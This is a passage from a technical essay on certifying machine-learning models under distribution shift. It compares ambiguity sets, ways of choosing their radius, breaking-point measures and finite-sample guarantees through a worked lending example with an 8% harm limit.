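To maximize the harm rate, the adversary moves everyone within ε of being harmed across the boundary, then moves a fraction ρ of the population from further away. If the model harms 3.6% of people, another 2% are within ε of being harmed, and ρ is 1%, the worst-case harm rate is 6.6%.

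Aolaritei and colleagues use these sets for conformal prediction, which takes a model's past errors and computes a margin that should contain the next error with a chosen probability. Without shift, a 90% margin is roughly the 90th percentile of the past errors. If the distribution of errors can shift within the set, the worst-case 90th percentile is

(the 90 + 100ρ percentile of the past errors) + ε.

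With ρ = 0.03, the developers take the 93rd percentile and add ε. If ρ reaches 0.1, no finite margin is safe, because the adversary can make a tenth of the errors arbitrarily large. The parameters can also describe shifts in the original data. If the error changes by at most k times the distance a data point moves, a set with parameters ε and ρ for the data gives a set with parameters kε and ρ for the errors.

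Small groups are again a problem when the constraint is a fairness gap. If the adversary can change 1% of the population, it could make all of those changes in a group that makes up 5%. That would alter a fifth of the group and could change its acceptance rate by up to 20 points. Giving each group its own ρ, as Chen and colleagues do with their budgets, would prevent this.

### When a frozen part moves

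In the running example, holding part of the distribution fixed lowers the worst harm rate. At a Hellinger radius of 0.1, the worst harm rate is 4.6% if only the proportions of groups and labels can change, and almost 11% if everything can. With a limit of 8%, the model passes only if we assume that nothing but these proportions changes.

Suppose the recession doubles the harm rate in group 1 to 20% and changes nothing else. The overall rate becomes 5.6%, above the certified 4.6%, even though the new population may be at a distance of only 0.045, less than half the radius. The certificate does not cover this population because it holds the harm rate in group 1 fixed. Thams and colleagues likewise caution that, with their method, a worst case over the wrong shifts can be misleadingly low.

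One remedy is to allow small changes in the part assumed fixed. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, do this for a vehicle that must avoid other traffic. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of an observable quantity, such as traffic density. At deployment, the vehicle measures that quantity, generates matching errors and computes a conformal margin from them. It then enlarges the margin to allow for the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real errors.

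Their simulation had two other road users, whose destinations shifted progressively further across ten environments. They trained the generative model on five of these. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, a margin from fixed training data led to frequent safety violations, and the generative model without the extra distance did not prevent violations either. With the extra distance, the vehicle was almost always safe and the margins met their 90% target in all ten environments. Continual replanning also prevented many collisions, even where the margins failed.

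Rahaman and colleagues use data at nearby values of the observable quantity to estimate the extra distance at an unseen value. This is reasonable if the errors vary smoothly with the quantity, but it adds one more structural assumption.

The lender can add a distance bound to its range of shares in the same way, keeping group 1's share between 10% and 40% while letting the distribution inside each group move by a Hellinger distance of up to h. At h = 0 the worst harm rate is 5.2%, as before. At h = 0.03 the rates inside the groups can rise from 2% and 10% to 3.4% and 12.7%, and the overall worst case is 7.1%. The worst case reaches the 8% limit at h ≈ 0.043, where the group rates are about 4% and 14%. The lender can then judge whether a recession could plausibly push the rates that high.

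## How conservative each set is

A lender who certifies a model only against changes in the mix of groups gets a smaller upper bound on the harm rate than one who certifies it against every nearby population. To measure the difference without sampling error, we can treat the harm rates in the running example, 2% in group 0 and 10% in group 1, as exact population rates. Group 1 makes up 20% of the training population and between 10% and 40% of the deployment population. The limit on the harm rate is 8%.

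If only the shares can change, the worst case is 5.2% and the model passes. If the lender instead uses an f-divergence ball just large enough to contain the same range of shares, the model fails with any of the four common divergences.

### One shift, five sets

The 40% end of the range determines the radius, because it lies further from 20% than the 10% end does. At 40%, members of group 1 have weight 2 and members of group 0 have weight 0.75, so the chi-square divergence is

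0.2 × (2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.75 − 1)² = 0.25.

The overall harm rate in training is 3.6%, and the chi-square formula gives a worst case of

0.036 + √(0.25 × 0.036 × 0.964) = 0.129.

For KL, the radius is 0.4 log 2 + 0.6 log 0.75 = 0.105. The worst-case harm rate q solves

q log(q/0.036) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.964) = 0.105,

which gives q = 0.148. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − √(0.2 × 0.4) − √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.0243, so the radius is 0.156. The worst case solves √(0.036q) + √(0.964(1 − q)) = 1 − 0.0243, which gives q = 0.160. Under total variation the radius is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the adversary simply adds it to the harm rate.

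| What the set allows | Radius | Worst-case harm rate | Largest certifiable share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only group shares change | none | 5.2% | 75% |
| Chi-square ball | 0.25 | 12.9% | 29% |
| KL ball | 0.105 | 14.8% | 29% |
| Hellinger ball | 0.156 | 16.0% | 28% |
| Total variation ball | 0.2 | 23.6% | 24% |

The last column shows how far group 1 could grow before the lender lost the certificate. For the balls, it comes from shrinking the radius until the model just meets the 8% limit, then finding the largest share of group 1 that still fits inside the ball. A lender who expects group 1 to reach 40% could not certify this model with any of them.

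All four ball bounds also exceed 10%, the harm rate in a population made up entirely of group 1, so no change in the mix of groups could produce harm rates that high.

Prediction margins become more conservative in the same way. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, prove that the worst-case percentile of a model's errors over an f-divergence ball is an ordinary percentile at a higher level, which depends only on the divergence, the radius and the percentile wanted. With the chi-square ball above, a margin that must hold for 90% of cases has to use the 97.6th percentile of past errors. (They halve the chi-square divergence, so their radius for this ball would be 0.125.)

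### Who is in the worst population

The chi-square adversary reaches 12.9% by giving each harmed person a weight of about 3.6 and everyone else a weight of 0.90, regardless of group. Group 1's share rises only from 20% to 23%, while the harm rate rises from 2% to 7.5% in group 0 and from 10% to 31% in group 1. The lender chose the radius to allow for a change in the group mix, but the worst population in the ball differs mainly in having higher harm rates within both groups.

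The chi-square formula shows exactly what this costs. The variance of a yes-or-no harm is 0.036 × 0.964 = 0.0347. Only a small part of it comes from the difference between the groups' harm rates:

0.2 × 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.00102.

The rest is variation among people in the same group. An adversary who can change only the group shares can exploit only the between-group part, and putting that part into the formula gives 0.036 + √(0.25 × 0.00102) = 0.052, the demographic worst case. An adversary who can reweight anyone exploits all of the variance. The increase over the training rate is therefore larger by a factor of

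√(0.0347/0.00102) = 5.8.

The factor is the same at every radius where the chi-square formula is exact. It depends on the share of the variance in harm that the group attribute explains, which is only 3% here. If all the harm occurred in group 1, at a rate of 18%, the overall rate would still be 3.6%, but the factor would be 2.6.

### How large a ball demographic change needs

Taturyan and colleagues make a similar comparison to explain why they avoid distance balls. They compute the smallest KL radius that covers every share of group 1 within a symmetric range:

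| Shares to cover | Training share 0.2 | Training share 0.3 | Training share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| From 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

They argue that balls this large contain populations in which the features and labels within each group are arbitrarily corrupted, so the worst case reflects that corruption and gives no information about demographic change. They support this by reasoning, without computing a bound at any of these radii, but such a bound is easy to compute in the running example.

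At a radius of 1.15, the KL bound on the harm rate is 55%. The true worst case for shares between 0.1 and 0.9 is 9.2%, so the bound is useless to a lender with a limit near 8%. The bound is less loose at 0.08, the smallest radius in the table. If the groups were the same size in training, with the same harm rates of 2% and 10%, the true worst case for shares between 0.3 and 0.7 would be 7.6%. The KL bound is 17.7%, which is more than twice as high but still rules out a wide range of higher rates.

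"Arbitrarily" is too strong for overall harm rates. Making an outcome universal requires a radius of −log p, where p is the outcome's probability in training, so at a radius of 1.15 the adversary can do this only to outcomes that already affect at least 32% of people. Within a small group, the word is nearly accurate. If group 1 is 20% of the population, changing everyone in it requires only a fifth of the radius, so the adversary can make universal any outcome that already affects 0.3% of the group. It can therefore have the model accept all of group 1 or none of it, which opens a parity gap of at least 50 percentage points. Changing the groups' shares does not affect that gap. Taturyan and colleagues' conclusion holds for demographic parity, the main constraint they study.

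This argument does not apply to all worst-case methods. Taturyan and colleagues point out that Group DRO, which trains a model to minimize the loss of the worst-off group, already optimizes over exactly the populations that differ in group shares. In the running example, its worst case is 10%, even if those shares can take any value.

### Sets that do not contain one another

The chi-square ball in the first table contains every population in the lender's demographic set, so its bound must be at least as high as the demographic set's. In other pairs, neither set contains the other. The Wasserstein ball that Ehyaei and colleagues use does not allow a person's group to change, so it contains no population whose share of group 1 differs from the training population's. A demographic set contains no population in which everyone's income falls by 1%. The two sets have only the training population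 in common.

Neither certificate therefore implies the other, and comparing their numbers can mislead. Suppose the Wasserstein ball is so small that the adversary can move only 0.4% of people into harm. The Wasserstein certificate is then 4.0%, which looks better than the demographic certificate of 5.2%. But if group 1 grows to 40% of the population, the harm rate is 5.2%, and the Wasserstein certificate doesn't apply because that population is outside the ball.

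A finite cost on group membership would allow the ball to include demographic shifts. Let C be the cost of changing someone's group, and take q = 1. Raising group 1's share from 20% to 40% means moving 20% of the population from group 0 to group 1. The features of the people who move must also change to match those of the existing members of group 1. If D is the least average cost of these feature changes per person moved, the shift has distance 0.2 × (C + D). Where the groups repay at different rates, some labels must change as well, so the developers would also need a finite cost on labels.

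A set with a radius that large may include far more shifts than the developers want. In the earlier sample of 1,000 people, an adversary could raise the harm rate to 8% within a radius of 0.0022 by moving the 44 people nearest to harm. The radius for the demographic shift is below 0.0022 only if C + D is less than 0.011, about a fifth of those 44 people's average distance from harm.

Making C very small causes a different problem for fairness gaps. Suppose a model accepts half of each group, with 800 people in group 0 and 200 in group 1. If the adversary relabels 50 accepted members of group 1 as members of group 0, the acceptance rates become 53% and 33%. This opens a 20-point gap without changing anyone's features or the model's decisions. Relabeling also changes the denominators of the rates, so Ehyaei and colleagues' reduction to an ordinary expectation no longer works. Developers would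 have to fix the group proportions at many values and solve a separate problem for each.

Even f-divergence balls sized for the same shift do not contain one another. A population with no members of group 1 has a chi-square divergence of exactly 0.25 from the training population, so it belongs to the chi-square ball in the first table. Its KL divergence is 0.223, more than twice the radius of the KL ball, so it lies outside that ball. The worst population in the KL ball, with a harm rate of 14.8%, lies outside the chi-square ball.

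General inequalities between divergences can convert a certificate for one divergence into a certificate for another, but the resulting bound is often much looser. Kang and colleagues suggest extending their Hellinger certificates to total variation through the relation H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H. To cover every population within a total variation of 0.2, the Hellinger radius must be √0.2 ≈ 0.447. In the running example, the worst case at that radius is 55%, while the direct calculation for total variation gives 23.6%.

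### A comparison on Gaussian data

In 2022, Kang and colleagues compared their fairness certificate with a Wasserstein certificate from *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017). Both certificates bound a model's average loss over nearby populations, and Kang and colleagues report that theirs is much tighter.

Kang and colleagues used synthetic data with two features. The features are centred on (−2, −0.5) for people with label 0 and on (2, 0.5) for people with label 1, and both clusters have a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the second feature determines a person's group. To compare a Hellinger radius with a Wasserstein one, they considered a shift of the whole population by a vector of length s. The Wasserstein distance is then s, and the Hellinger distance is √(1 − exp(−s²/8)), so a Wasserstein radius of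 1 corresponds to a Hellinger radius of 0.34.

This matches the radii for only one kind of shift, and the two balls still differ on others. The Hellinger ball of radius 0.34 includes populations in which arbitrarily distant newcomers have replaced 22% of the people. The Wasserstein ball of radius 1 excludes most of those but includes populations concentrated on a few points, which are at Hellinger distance 1 from any smooth distribution.

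Kang and colleagues' certificate also has to cover only populations with equal base rates, while the Wasserstein certificate must cover every population in its ball. With these clusters, the nearest population with equal base rates is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.14. Below that radius, their certificate does not exist, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, but the Wasserstein certificate still does.

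Part of the looseness may also come from how Sinha and colleagues compute their bound. Their method needs a transport penalty λ large enough to make the adversary's problem concave, but the tightest bound may require a smaller λ. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the fairness condition, the shape of the ball and the algorithm. Rerunning Kang and colleagues' certificate without the equal-base-rates condition would show how much of the advantage comes from that condition.

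### The case for large sets

Defenders of large sets accept that their bounds are looser. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) states that its f-divergence approach is more conservative than methods that use knowledge of the relevant subpopulations, though it can still perform well. Defenders reply that a narrow set gives a tight bound because it excludes the difficult shifts by assumption. The demographic certificate of 5.2% is low because the lender has assumed, without evidence, that harm rates within the groups will not change.

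Citing the statistician Michael Jordan, Cauchois and colleagues argue that covariate shifts are no more plausible in practice than more general shifts, especially when unrecorded factors influence both the features and the outcome. They therefore do not restrict their sets to any particular structure.

The harm rate can exceed a demographic certificate when a hidden attribute shifts. Suppose 5% of applicants in the running example have irregular incomes, which the lender does not record, and the model harms 40% of them. These applicants account for more than half of the overall harm rate of 3.6%. If their share grows to 15% while the shares of groups 0 and 1 stay the same, the overall harm rate rises to 7.4%, well above the demographic certificate of 5.2%. All four balls in the first table contain this shifted population, so their certificates remain valid.

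Supporters of structured sets answer that experts can judge which changes are plausible. Thams and colleagues illustrate the process with their simulated hospital, where the model's accuracy in training is 75%. With no limit on how testing rates can change, worst-case accuracy is 16%, in a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. An expert would reject that case, so the researchers limit how differently the rates for sick and healthy patients can change. Worst-case accuracy improves to 50%, but in that case the hospital tests nobody. Finally, they require the log-odds of a test to change equally for all patients and limit the size of the change. In the worst case, testing then falls to about 11% of healthy patients and 49% of sick ones, and accuracy is 69%.

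Each step removes a population that an expert would find absurd, but it also removes others that an expert might not. For example, the final set excludes a hospital that changed its testing policy only for sick patients. The model is the same throughout, so the improvement from 16% to 69% comes entirely from assumptions about the hospital.

Data from the deployment population can replace some of this judgement. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, study decisions with uncertain costs and find that a worst-case ball has to be very large to cover a shift, which makes the decisions over-conservative. They instead assume covariate shift or label shift and reweight the training data to match deployment, estimating the weights from a sample of deployment features. The advantage over a ball thus comes partly from assuming a type of shift and partly from the deployment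 sample, which a developer facing an unknown shift does not have.

Recording more attributes also makes the certified bound less conservative. If the lender in the example starts to record which applicants have irregular income, it can certify the model for a range of shares of those applicants. This attribute explains about 20% of the variance in harm, compared with 3% for group membership. The worst-case harm rate over a chi-square ball would therefore rise 2.2 times as much as it does under the named shift, instead of 5.8 times as much with group membership. For a share of up to 15%, the lender could certify a harm rate of 7.4% and meet its limit, while the smallest chi-square ball containing the same shift would give 12.1%.

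## How the size of the set is chosen

The lender could certify its model for applicant pools in which up to 15% have irregular incomes, but its records give no reason to expect the share to stay within that limit. Training data cannot determine how much of the radius is needed to cover real change, so every rule for choosing that part needs outside information or an assumption in its place.

### Expert judgement

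The most direct way to choose the size is to ask someone who knows how the data might change. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* gives the example of a survey that an agency uses to predict homelessness. If the agency rewords a question, people's answers change even though their risk does not.

The paper's method turns an expert's opinions into transport costs for a Wasserstein ball. For each numerical feature, the expert gives a distance u and the probability c that a person's value will change by at most u. The transport cost per unit of change is then −log(1 − c)/u. For a feature with k categories, the expert gives the probability c that a person's category will stay the same, and the transport cost of switching is log(c(k − 1)/(1 − c)). The ball's radius is −log θ, where θ is a robustness level between 0 and 1, so a smaller θ gives a larger ball.

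Suppose an expert is 90% sure that an applicant's income will move by no more than $2,000, and 95% sure that their housing status, which has three categories, will stay the same. Moving income by $1,000 then counts as a distance of 1.15, and switching housing status counts as 3.64. At θ = 0.1 the radius is 2.3, so the adversary can move everyone's income by $2,000 or switch the housing status of 63% of applicants, although the expert expected only 5% to switch. The expert's estimates set the relative distances, but someone still has to choose θ.

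The expert's opinions imply a radius of 1.18, which covers the expected changes because, under the distributions that the method assumes, these average 1 per person for income and 0.18 for housing. But every numerical feature adds exactly 1 to this total, whatever the expert says about it. With 20 such features the radius exceeds 20, and the adversary can use all of it on income, changing the average applicant's income by about $17,000. The paper reports that its models still perform well when the expert's estimates are imprecise, but this does not validate the radius.

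### Changes between past data sets

A developer with data from several years or regions can measure the distances between them and use one of the larger distances as the radius. Suppose the lender has six years of records, which give five year-to-year changes. If the next change and the five past ones are all equally likely to be the largest, the next one has a 1/6 chance of exceeding the rest. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 past changes, and few lenders have 20 years of comparable records.

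The developer also has to compare the right data sets. In 2022, Chen and colleagues, who gave each group its own budget, examined US census survey records of 1.6 million people. Between states, several features were much more likely to have shifted than the label, which was whether someone earned more than $50,000. Within a state between 2014 and 2018, the label was more likely to have shifted than any feature. A lender expanding into other states could therefore prepare for the wrong kind of shift if it relied on its own data from past years. Chen and colleagues treat the size of the shift as given in their bounds and leave the question of what limits on future shifts are reasonable to later work.

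A newer approach lets the radius vary with current conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the next forecast error and uses that as the radius. For the 95% quantile, the training loss penalizes a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. A separate penalty on large radii lowers the target quantile. If this penalty has a twentieth of the weight of the quantile loss, the target falls from the 95% quantile to the 90% quantile. The method also tunes the radius to improve decisions, which can move it further from the stated quantile.

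### Searching the validation data for hard cases

Cauchois and colleagues estimate a radius from the validation data alone. They assume that future data could differ from the present data as much as some part of the present data differs from the whole. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the smallest subset to protect, such as a third of the validation data, and draw many random directions in feature space. A direction could be a weighted mix of income and age.
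2. Along each direction, find the band of people, at least as large as that subset, in which the model's prediction margin fails most often.
3. Widen the margin until it holds at the target rate in the worst band for most directions.
4. Find the f-divergence radius whose worst-case margin is equally wide.

Reversing the calculation in the previous section gives the chi-square radius. For example, if a 90% margin has to use the 97.6th percentile of past errors to pass the third step, the radius is 0.25. A faster version of the procedure regresses the errors on the features in half of the data, then searches only the direction in which the regression predicts the largest errors.

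The same idea works for a limit on harm. Suppose the lender considers only subsets defined by group and wants to protect any that make up at least 20% of applicants. Group 1 has the highest harm rate of these, at 10%. The bound on the harm rate rises from 3.6% to 10% at a KL radius of 0.040. A population made up entirely of group 1 has a KL divergence of 1.61 from the original population, far outside this ball, but the bound still covers its harm rate. The developers must still choose the minimum subset size, and the radius depends on it. If they protect only subsets of at least half the applicants, the worst harm rate is 5.2% and the radius falls to 0.003.

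In 2020 Cauchois and colleagues tested the procedure on new versions of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by following the original instructions. Ordinary prediction sets, which list the labels an image might have, contained the right label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets contained the right label more often on both collections and were not much larger.

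However, good coverage does not show that the radius was right. In another test, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the chi-square radius at 0.01 and simulated shifts in nine data sets. Average coverage exceeded the target on five data sets whose reported divergences, from 0.02 to 3.65, were all larger than the radius. Prediction sets can still reach the target coverage under such a shift if it is less harmful than the worst case within the radius.

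The procedure also cannot find people missing from the validation data, such as the farmers near the lender's new branches. Cauchois and colleagues call the procedure "still heuristic" and say that how to choose the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring open question.

### Cross-validation

Developers often choose the radius by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, train models with several radii on all but one part, and keep the radius that gives the lowest average loss on the parts left out. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) notes that cross-validation is typically a heuristic with few rigorous guarantees, particularly for small samples.

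Cross-validation can't account for shift when choosing the radius, because every fold comes from the training distribution. A larger radius can lower the validation loss only by preventing overfitting. With enough data, the chosen radius will therefore tend to be near zero, however far the deployment population is going to move. If the model is already fixed, changing the radius changes the certificate but not the predictions, so all radii have the same validation loss.

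Tests under shift can use a radius that was tuned on unshifted data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a radius of 0.02 in its tests on corrupted images because that was the smallest value that met its guarantee without shift. The paper calls this a design choice, not a certified value.

Developers can get information about shift by holding out whole regions or years of data instead of random subsets. This measures past shifts, and they need as many of those as before.

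### A small sample from deployment

A lender sees new applicants' features immediately but may wait years to learn whether they repay. The features of early applicants can still narrow the set. If 35 of the first 100 applicants at the new branches belong to group 1, a 95% confidence interval for the group's share runs from about 26% to 44%. This interval can replace the guess of 10% to 40%.

Outcome data would give a direct estimate of the harm rate, but 100 outcomes are too few. If the model harms 5 of those 100 people, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 10.2%, above the 8% limit.

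Features alone do not show whether harm rates within the groups have changed. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) offers a way to estimate how large such hidden changes might be. It analyses 680 studies in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. Adjusting for participants' age, gender, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the differences between sites. But measured in standard deviations, the unexplained change was usually no larger than the change in those characteristics.

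This suggests a rule for the radius. The analyst measures how many standard deviations the mean of each feature has moved and takes the root mean square of these shifts. The analyst then allows the average outcome, after adjusting for features, to move by the same number of standard deviations, measured on the variation that remains after the adjustment. In the 2024 tests, intervals based on this rule kept their coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. The worst-case intervals also covered the results, but only after Jin and colleagues had set the size of the worst-case shift using data that would normally be unavailable.

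The rule works less well for the lender. If group 1's share rises from 20% to 40%, the mean of the group indicator moves by half a standard deviation. If the lender also records three features that stay the same, the root mean square shift across the four features is 0.25. The standard deviation of harm after adjusting for group is about 0.18, so the rule adds 4.6 percentage points to the 5.2% that the new group mix already explains. The bound is then 9.8%, and the model fails. If the lender records 12 more features that do not change, the added amount halves, the bound falls to 7.5% and the model passes, even though the population is the same.

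Jin and colleagues limit their finding to populations that differ in many small, accidental ways, as when laboratories try to replicate one another's studies. They say the pattern may fail when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. Opening branches in a new region is much more like that change in recruitment than like the small differences between laboratories.

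With enough labelled data from the new population, developers can adjust the ambiguity set until it works on that data. *A Unified Perspective* did this for Lévy-Prokhorov sets by measuring coverage on the corrupted images. For one level of corruption, a suitable set let every data point move by up to 0.002 and let 2% of them move anywhere. The prediction sets grew steeply as the first number increased, so even a modest overestimate would have made them much larger.

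Data from deployment can also move the centre of the set. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) corrects a fitted prediction with a calibration sample and centres the ball on the result. The required radius has one term for the remaining calibration error and one for approximating the corrected distribution with a finite number of simulated outcomes. Both terms vanish as the samples grow. A small radius is reasonable if the calibration data come from the deployment population, but it offers little protection if that population changes again.

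### Census figures for group shares

A demographic set needs only a range of shares. The lender can look up group 1's share of adults in every region where it plans to open a branch, then use the lowest and highest values as the ends of the interval. It can use population forecasts to extend the interval to later years.

The constraint applies to loan applicants, whose group shares can differ from those of the residents a census counts. Suppose group 1 makes up 35% of a region's adults, but its members are twice as likely to apply for a loan as others. Their share of applicants is then 0.70/(0.70 + 0.65) = 52%, just above the 51% at which Shifty could no longer certify the model from 1,000 held-out people. The lender should adjust the census figures using application rates from its existing branches, and widen the interval if advertising or prices will differ.

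### Reporting the breaking point

Instead of choosing a radius, developers can report the smallest shift that would break the constraint. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this the stability of a system. For a limit y on the average of ψ, it is

inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[ψ] ≥ y } = sup over λ of { λy − log E_P[exp(λψ)] }.

In the running example, the best λ is 0.845. The first term is then 0.0676 and the second is 0.0467, which gives the same KL radius of 0.021 as the two-number calculation.

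Namkoong and colleagues argue that analysts can more easily say how much loss they would tolerate than how large a KL divergence they expect. A reader can then trust a model if only an implausibly large shift would push its loss above the tolerated level. Namkoong and colleagues compare this reasoning to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which researchers trusted because only an implausibly strong hidden factor could have explained it away.

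Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, express the breaking point as exp(−D), where D is the smallest KL divergence that brings a quantity to zero. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. For g(θ), the harm rate minus the limit, the lender's model has an s-value of 0.98.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they say the threshold should depend on the expected shift. Their rule of thumb is far too strict for this constraint. With an 8% limit, the s-value falls to 0.6 only if the model harms no more than 0.005% of people in the training data.

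They also define a directional s-value, which allows only the distribution of a chosen variable to change. If that variable is the group, the breaking point is again a 75% share of group 1, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.70 and an s-value of 0.50. By the same rule of thumb, the model is stable under changes in the group mix but unstable under general reweighting.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly to rank results by stability. But for yes-or-no harms, the general s-value ranks models in the same order as their harm rates, so it adds nothing to that ranking. The directional s-value can distinguish between models with the same overall harm rate. If a model harms 3.6% of people in each group, its overall rate never reaches 8%, whatever the mix of groups, so its directional s-value is 0.

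Developers can also publish the whole curve of the bound against the radius. With KL, the worst-case harm rate is 5.6% at a radius of 0.005, 6.5% at 0.01, 8% at 0.021 and 10.9% at 0.05. Almost half of the rise to the limit happens by 0.005, so small disagreements about the radius matter most when the radius is small. The curve for group 1's share is a straight line, so disagreements about the share matter equally everywhere. Publishing the curve stops developers from quietly choosing the largest radius at which their model still passes.

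Robust satisficing applies the idea of starting from a tolerable loss to training. Developers set a target loss, and the method looks for the model whose loss rises above that target most slowly as the shift grows. Li and colleagues compare it with distributionally robust optimization when developers know only part of the shift. Their bounds favour distributionally robust optimization when developers know the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when they know the direction but have a poor estimate of the size.

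### Which numbers an auditor can judge

A KL radius of 0.021 is much harder for an auditor to judge than a 75% share of group 1. The radius could correspond to group 1's share rising to 29%, or to the mean of one normally distributed feature moving by a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither shift produces the worst population in the ball, in which harmed people are simply 2.2 times as common.

The 75% figure is easy to understand, but it holds only if the harm rates within the groups stay fixed. I would want the lender to also report that, at the current group mix, the model reaches its limit if harm rates in both groups rise by a factor of 2.2. An auditor could compare that factor with the change in harm rates during the last recession.

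An advantage of KL is that it needs no choice of units, since, as Namkoong and colleagues point out, rescaling the data does not change it. They also connect it to sampling. The chance that a random sample of m people from the training population has a harm rate of 8% or more is at most exp(−0.021m). This bound is 12% for 100 people and less than one in a billion for 1,000. It gives the radius a concrete meaning in terms of random variation between samples, but the auditor needs to know how populations change.

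The units of a Wasserstein radius depend on how the developers define distance between data points. Suppose changing income by $1,000 counts as a distance of 1, and so does changing housing status. A radius of 0.01 then allows an average income change of $10, or a change of housing status for 1% of people. If each dollar of income counts as 1 instead, the same radius allows an average change of one cent. If changing housing status counts as 10, only 0.1% of people can change status. Ehyaei and colleagues set the distance for changing a person's group to infinity, so no one's group can change.

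Defenders of Wasserstein sets reply that developers can state how they measure distance and translate the radius into everyday terms. In the earlier sample of 1,000 people, the breaking point of 0.0022 meant moving 44 people by an average of 0.05. If distance is measured in income alone and one unit is $10,000, the constraint holds until 44 particular applicants lose an average of about $500 each, and a loan officer can judge whether that is likely.

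Many developers avoid choosing units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. A given change in a feature then counts as a larger distance if that feature varied little in the past. If interest rates on applicants' debts had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points in the training data, a rise of 2 points for everyone is a distance of 10. A ball with a radius of 1 would exclude that shift, even though interest rates can easily rise that much within a few years.

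## What guarantee survives finite samples

Most of the worst-case calculations so far assumed that the harm rates of 2% and 10% were exact, but a lender has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose it tests its model on 5,000 people from the training population, and the model harms 80 of the 4,000 people in group 0 and 100 of the 1,000 in group 1. The observed rates are 2% and 10%, or 3.6% overall. The true rates could be higher, so a worst case computed from the sample may be too low even if the deployment population lies inside the ambiguity set.

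Developers can enlarge the set until it contains the training population P, or they can check only that the final bound is high enough. The second option takes far less data. In this section δ is again the probability that a guarantee fails, and r is the radius the developers want for the shift itself.

### Covering the training population

Because the Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, developers can add the allowance for sampling error to the allowance for shift. If W(P, P_N) ≤ ε_N with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the ball of radius r + ε_N around P_N contains the ball of radius r around P. The condition on ε_N does not depend on the model or the constraint, so the guarantee holds for every model simultaneously, including one chosen using the same data.

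The difficulty is the size of ε_N. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take it from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin, which assumes that extreme values are very rare. With enough data on d features (d = 2 needs a slightly different formula),

ε_N = ( log(c₁/δ) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(d, 2)),

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on N. With one feature, four times as much data halves ε_N. With 20 features, halving it takes 2²⁰ times as much, about a million.

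The reason is that a transport plan from P to P_N has to move everyone to one of the N data points, and with many features even the nearest data point is far away. Take 20 independent features, each spread evenly over an interval with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing the volume of N small balls with the volume of the whole space shows that the average person is at least 2.6 standard deviations from the nearest of 5,000 data points, and at least 1.8 from the nearest of 5 million. A shift that moves all 20 features by 0.3 standard deviations covers a distance of only 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.3. With 5,000 data points, the allowance for sampling error would therefore be almost twice as large as the allowance for a substantial shift. Correlated features bring the data points closer together, but the allowance can remain large.

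Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves call this radius too conservative in practice and recommend bootstrapping or cross-validation instead, neither of which can account for shift. They also point out that the worst case over a ball can exceed the true value even when the ball does not contain P. Later research builds on that observation.

### Bounding the value instead

When q = 1, the Wasserstein distance between P and P_N is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under P_N, taken over all functions with slope at most 1. With 20 features this class of functions is very large, and some are low at the data points and high in the gaps between them. A certificate for one model involves only one function, ψ.

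If ψ is linear with slope L and the features can take any value, the worst case over a ball is the sample mean of ψ plus L times the radius. The sample mean typically differs from the true mean by about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of ψ. A radius of a few times σ/(L√N) is therefore enough to cover the error, however many features there are.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy reached this rate in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016). They require the ball to contain some distribution under which the best parameters for P are optimal, but not necessarily P itself. Gao later proved finite-sample bounds at the same rate for general losses. However, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, point out that those bounds carry error terms that disappear only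 if the radius shrinks to zero, which it cannot do if it has to cover a lasting shift.

Azizian and colleagues remove the error terms and prove a guarantee for shifted populations. For a ball of radius ρ around P_N, with q = 2, the worst case is at least E_Q[ψ] for every Q with

W₂(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρ_N),

where ρ_N is of order 1/√N. If r = 0.3 and ρ_N = 0.05, a radius of 0.326 is enough, less than the 0.35 that simple addition would give. The result requires bounded data and losses that are twice differentiable, and it holds only up to a maximum radius.

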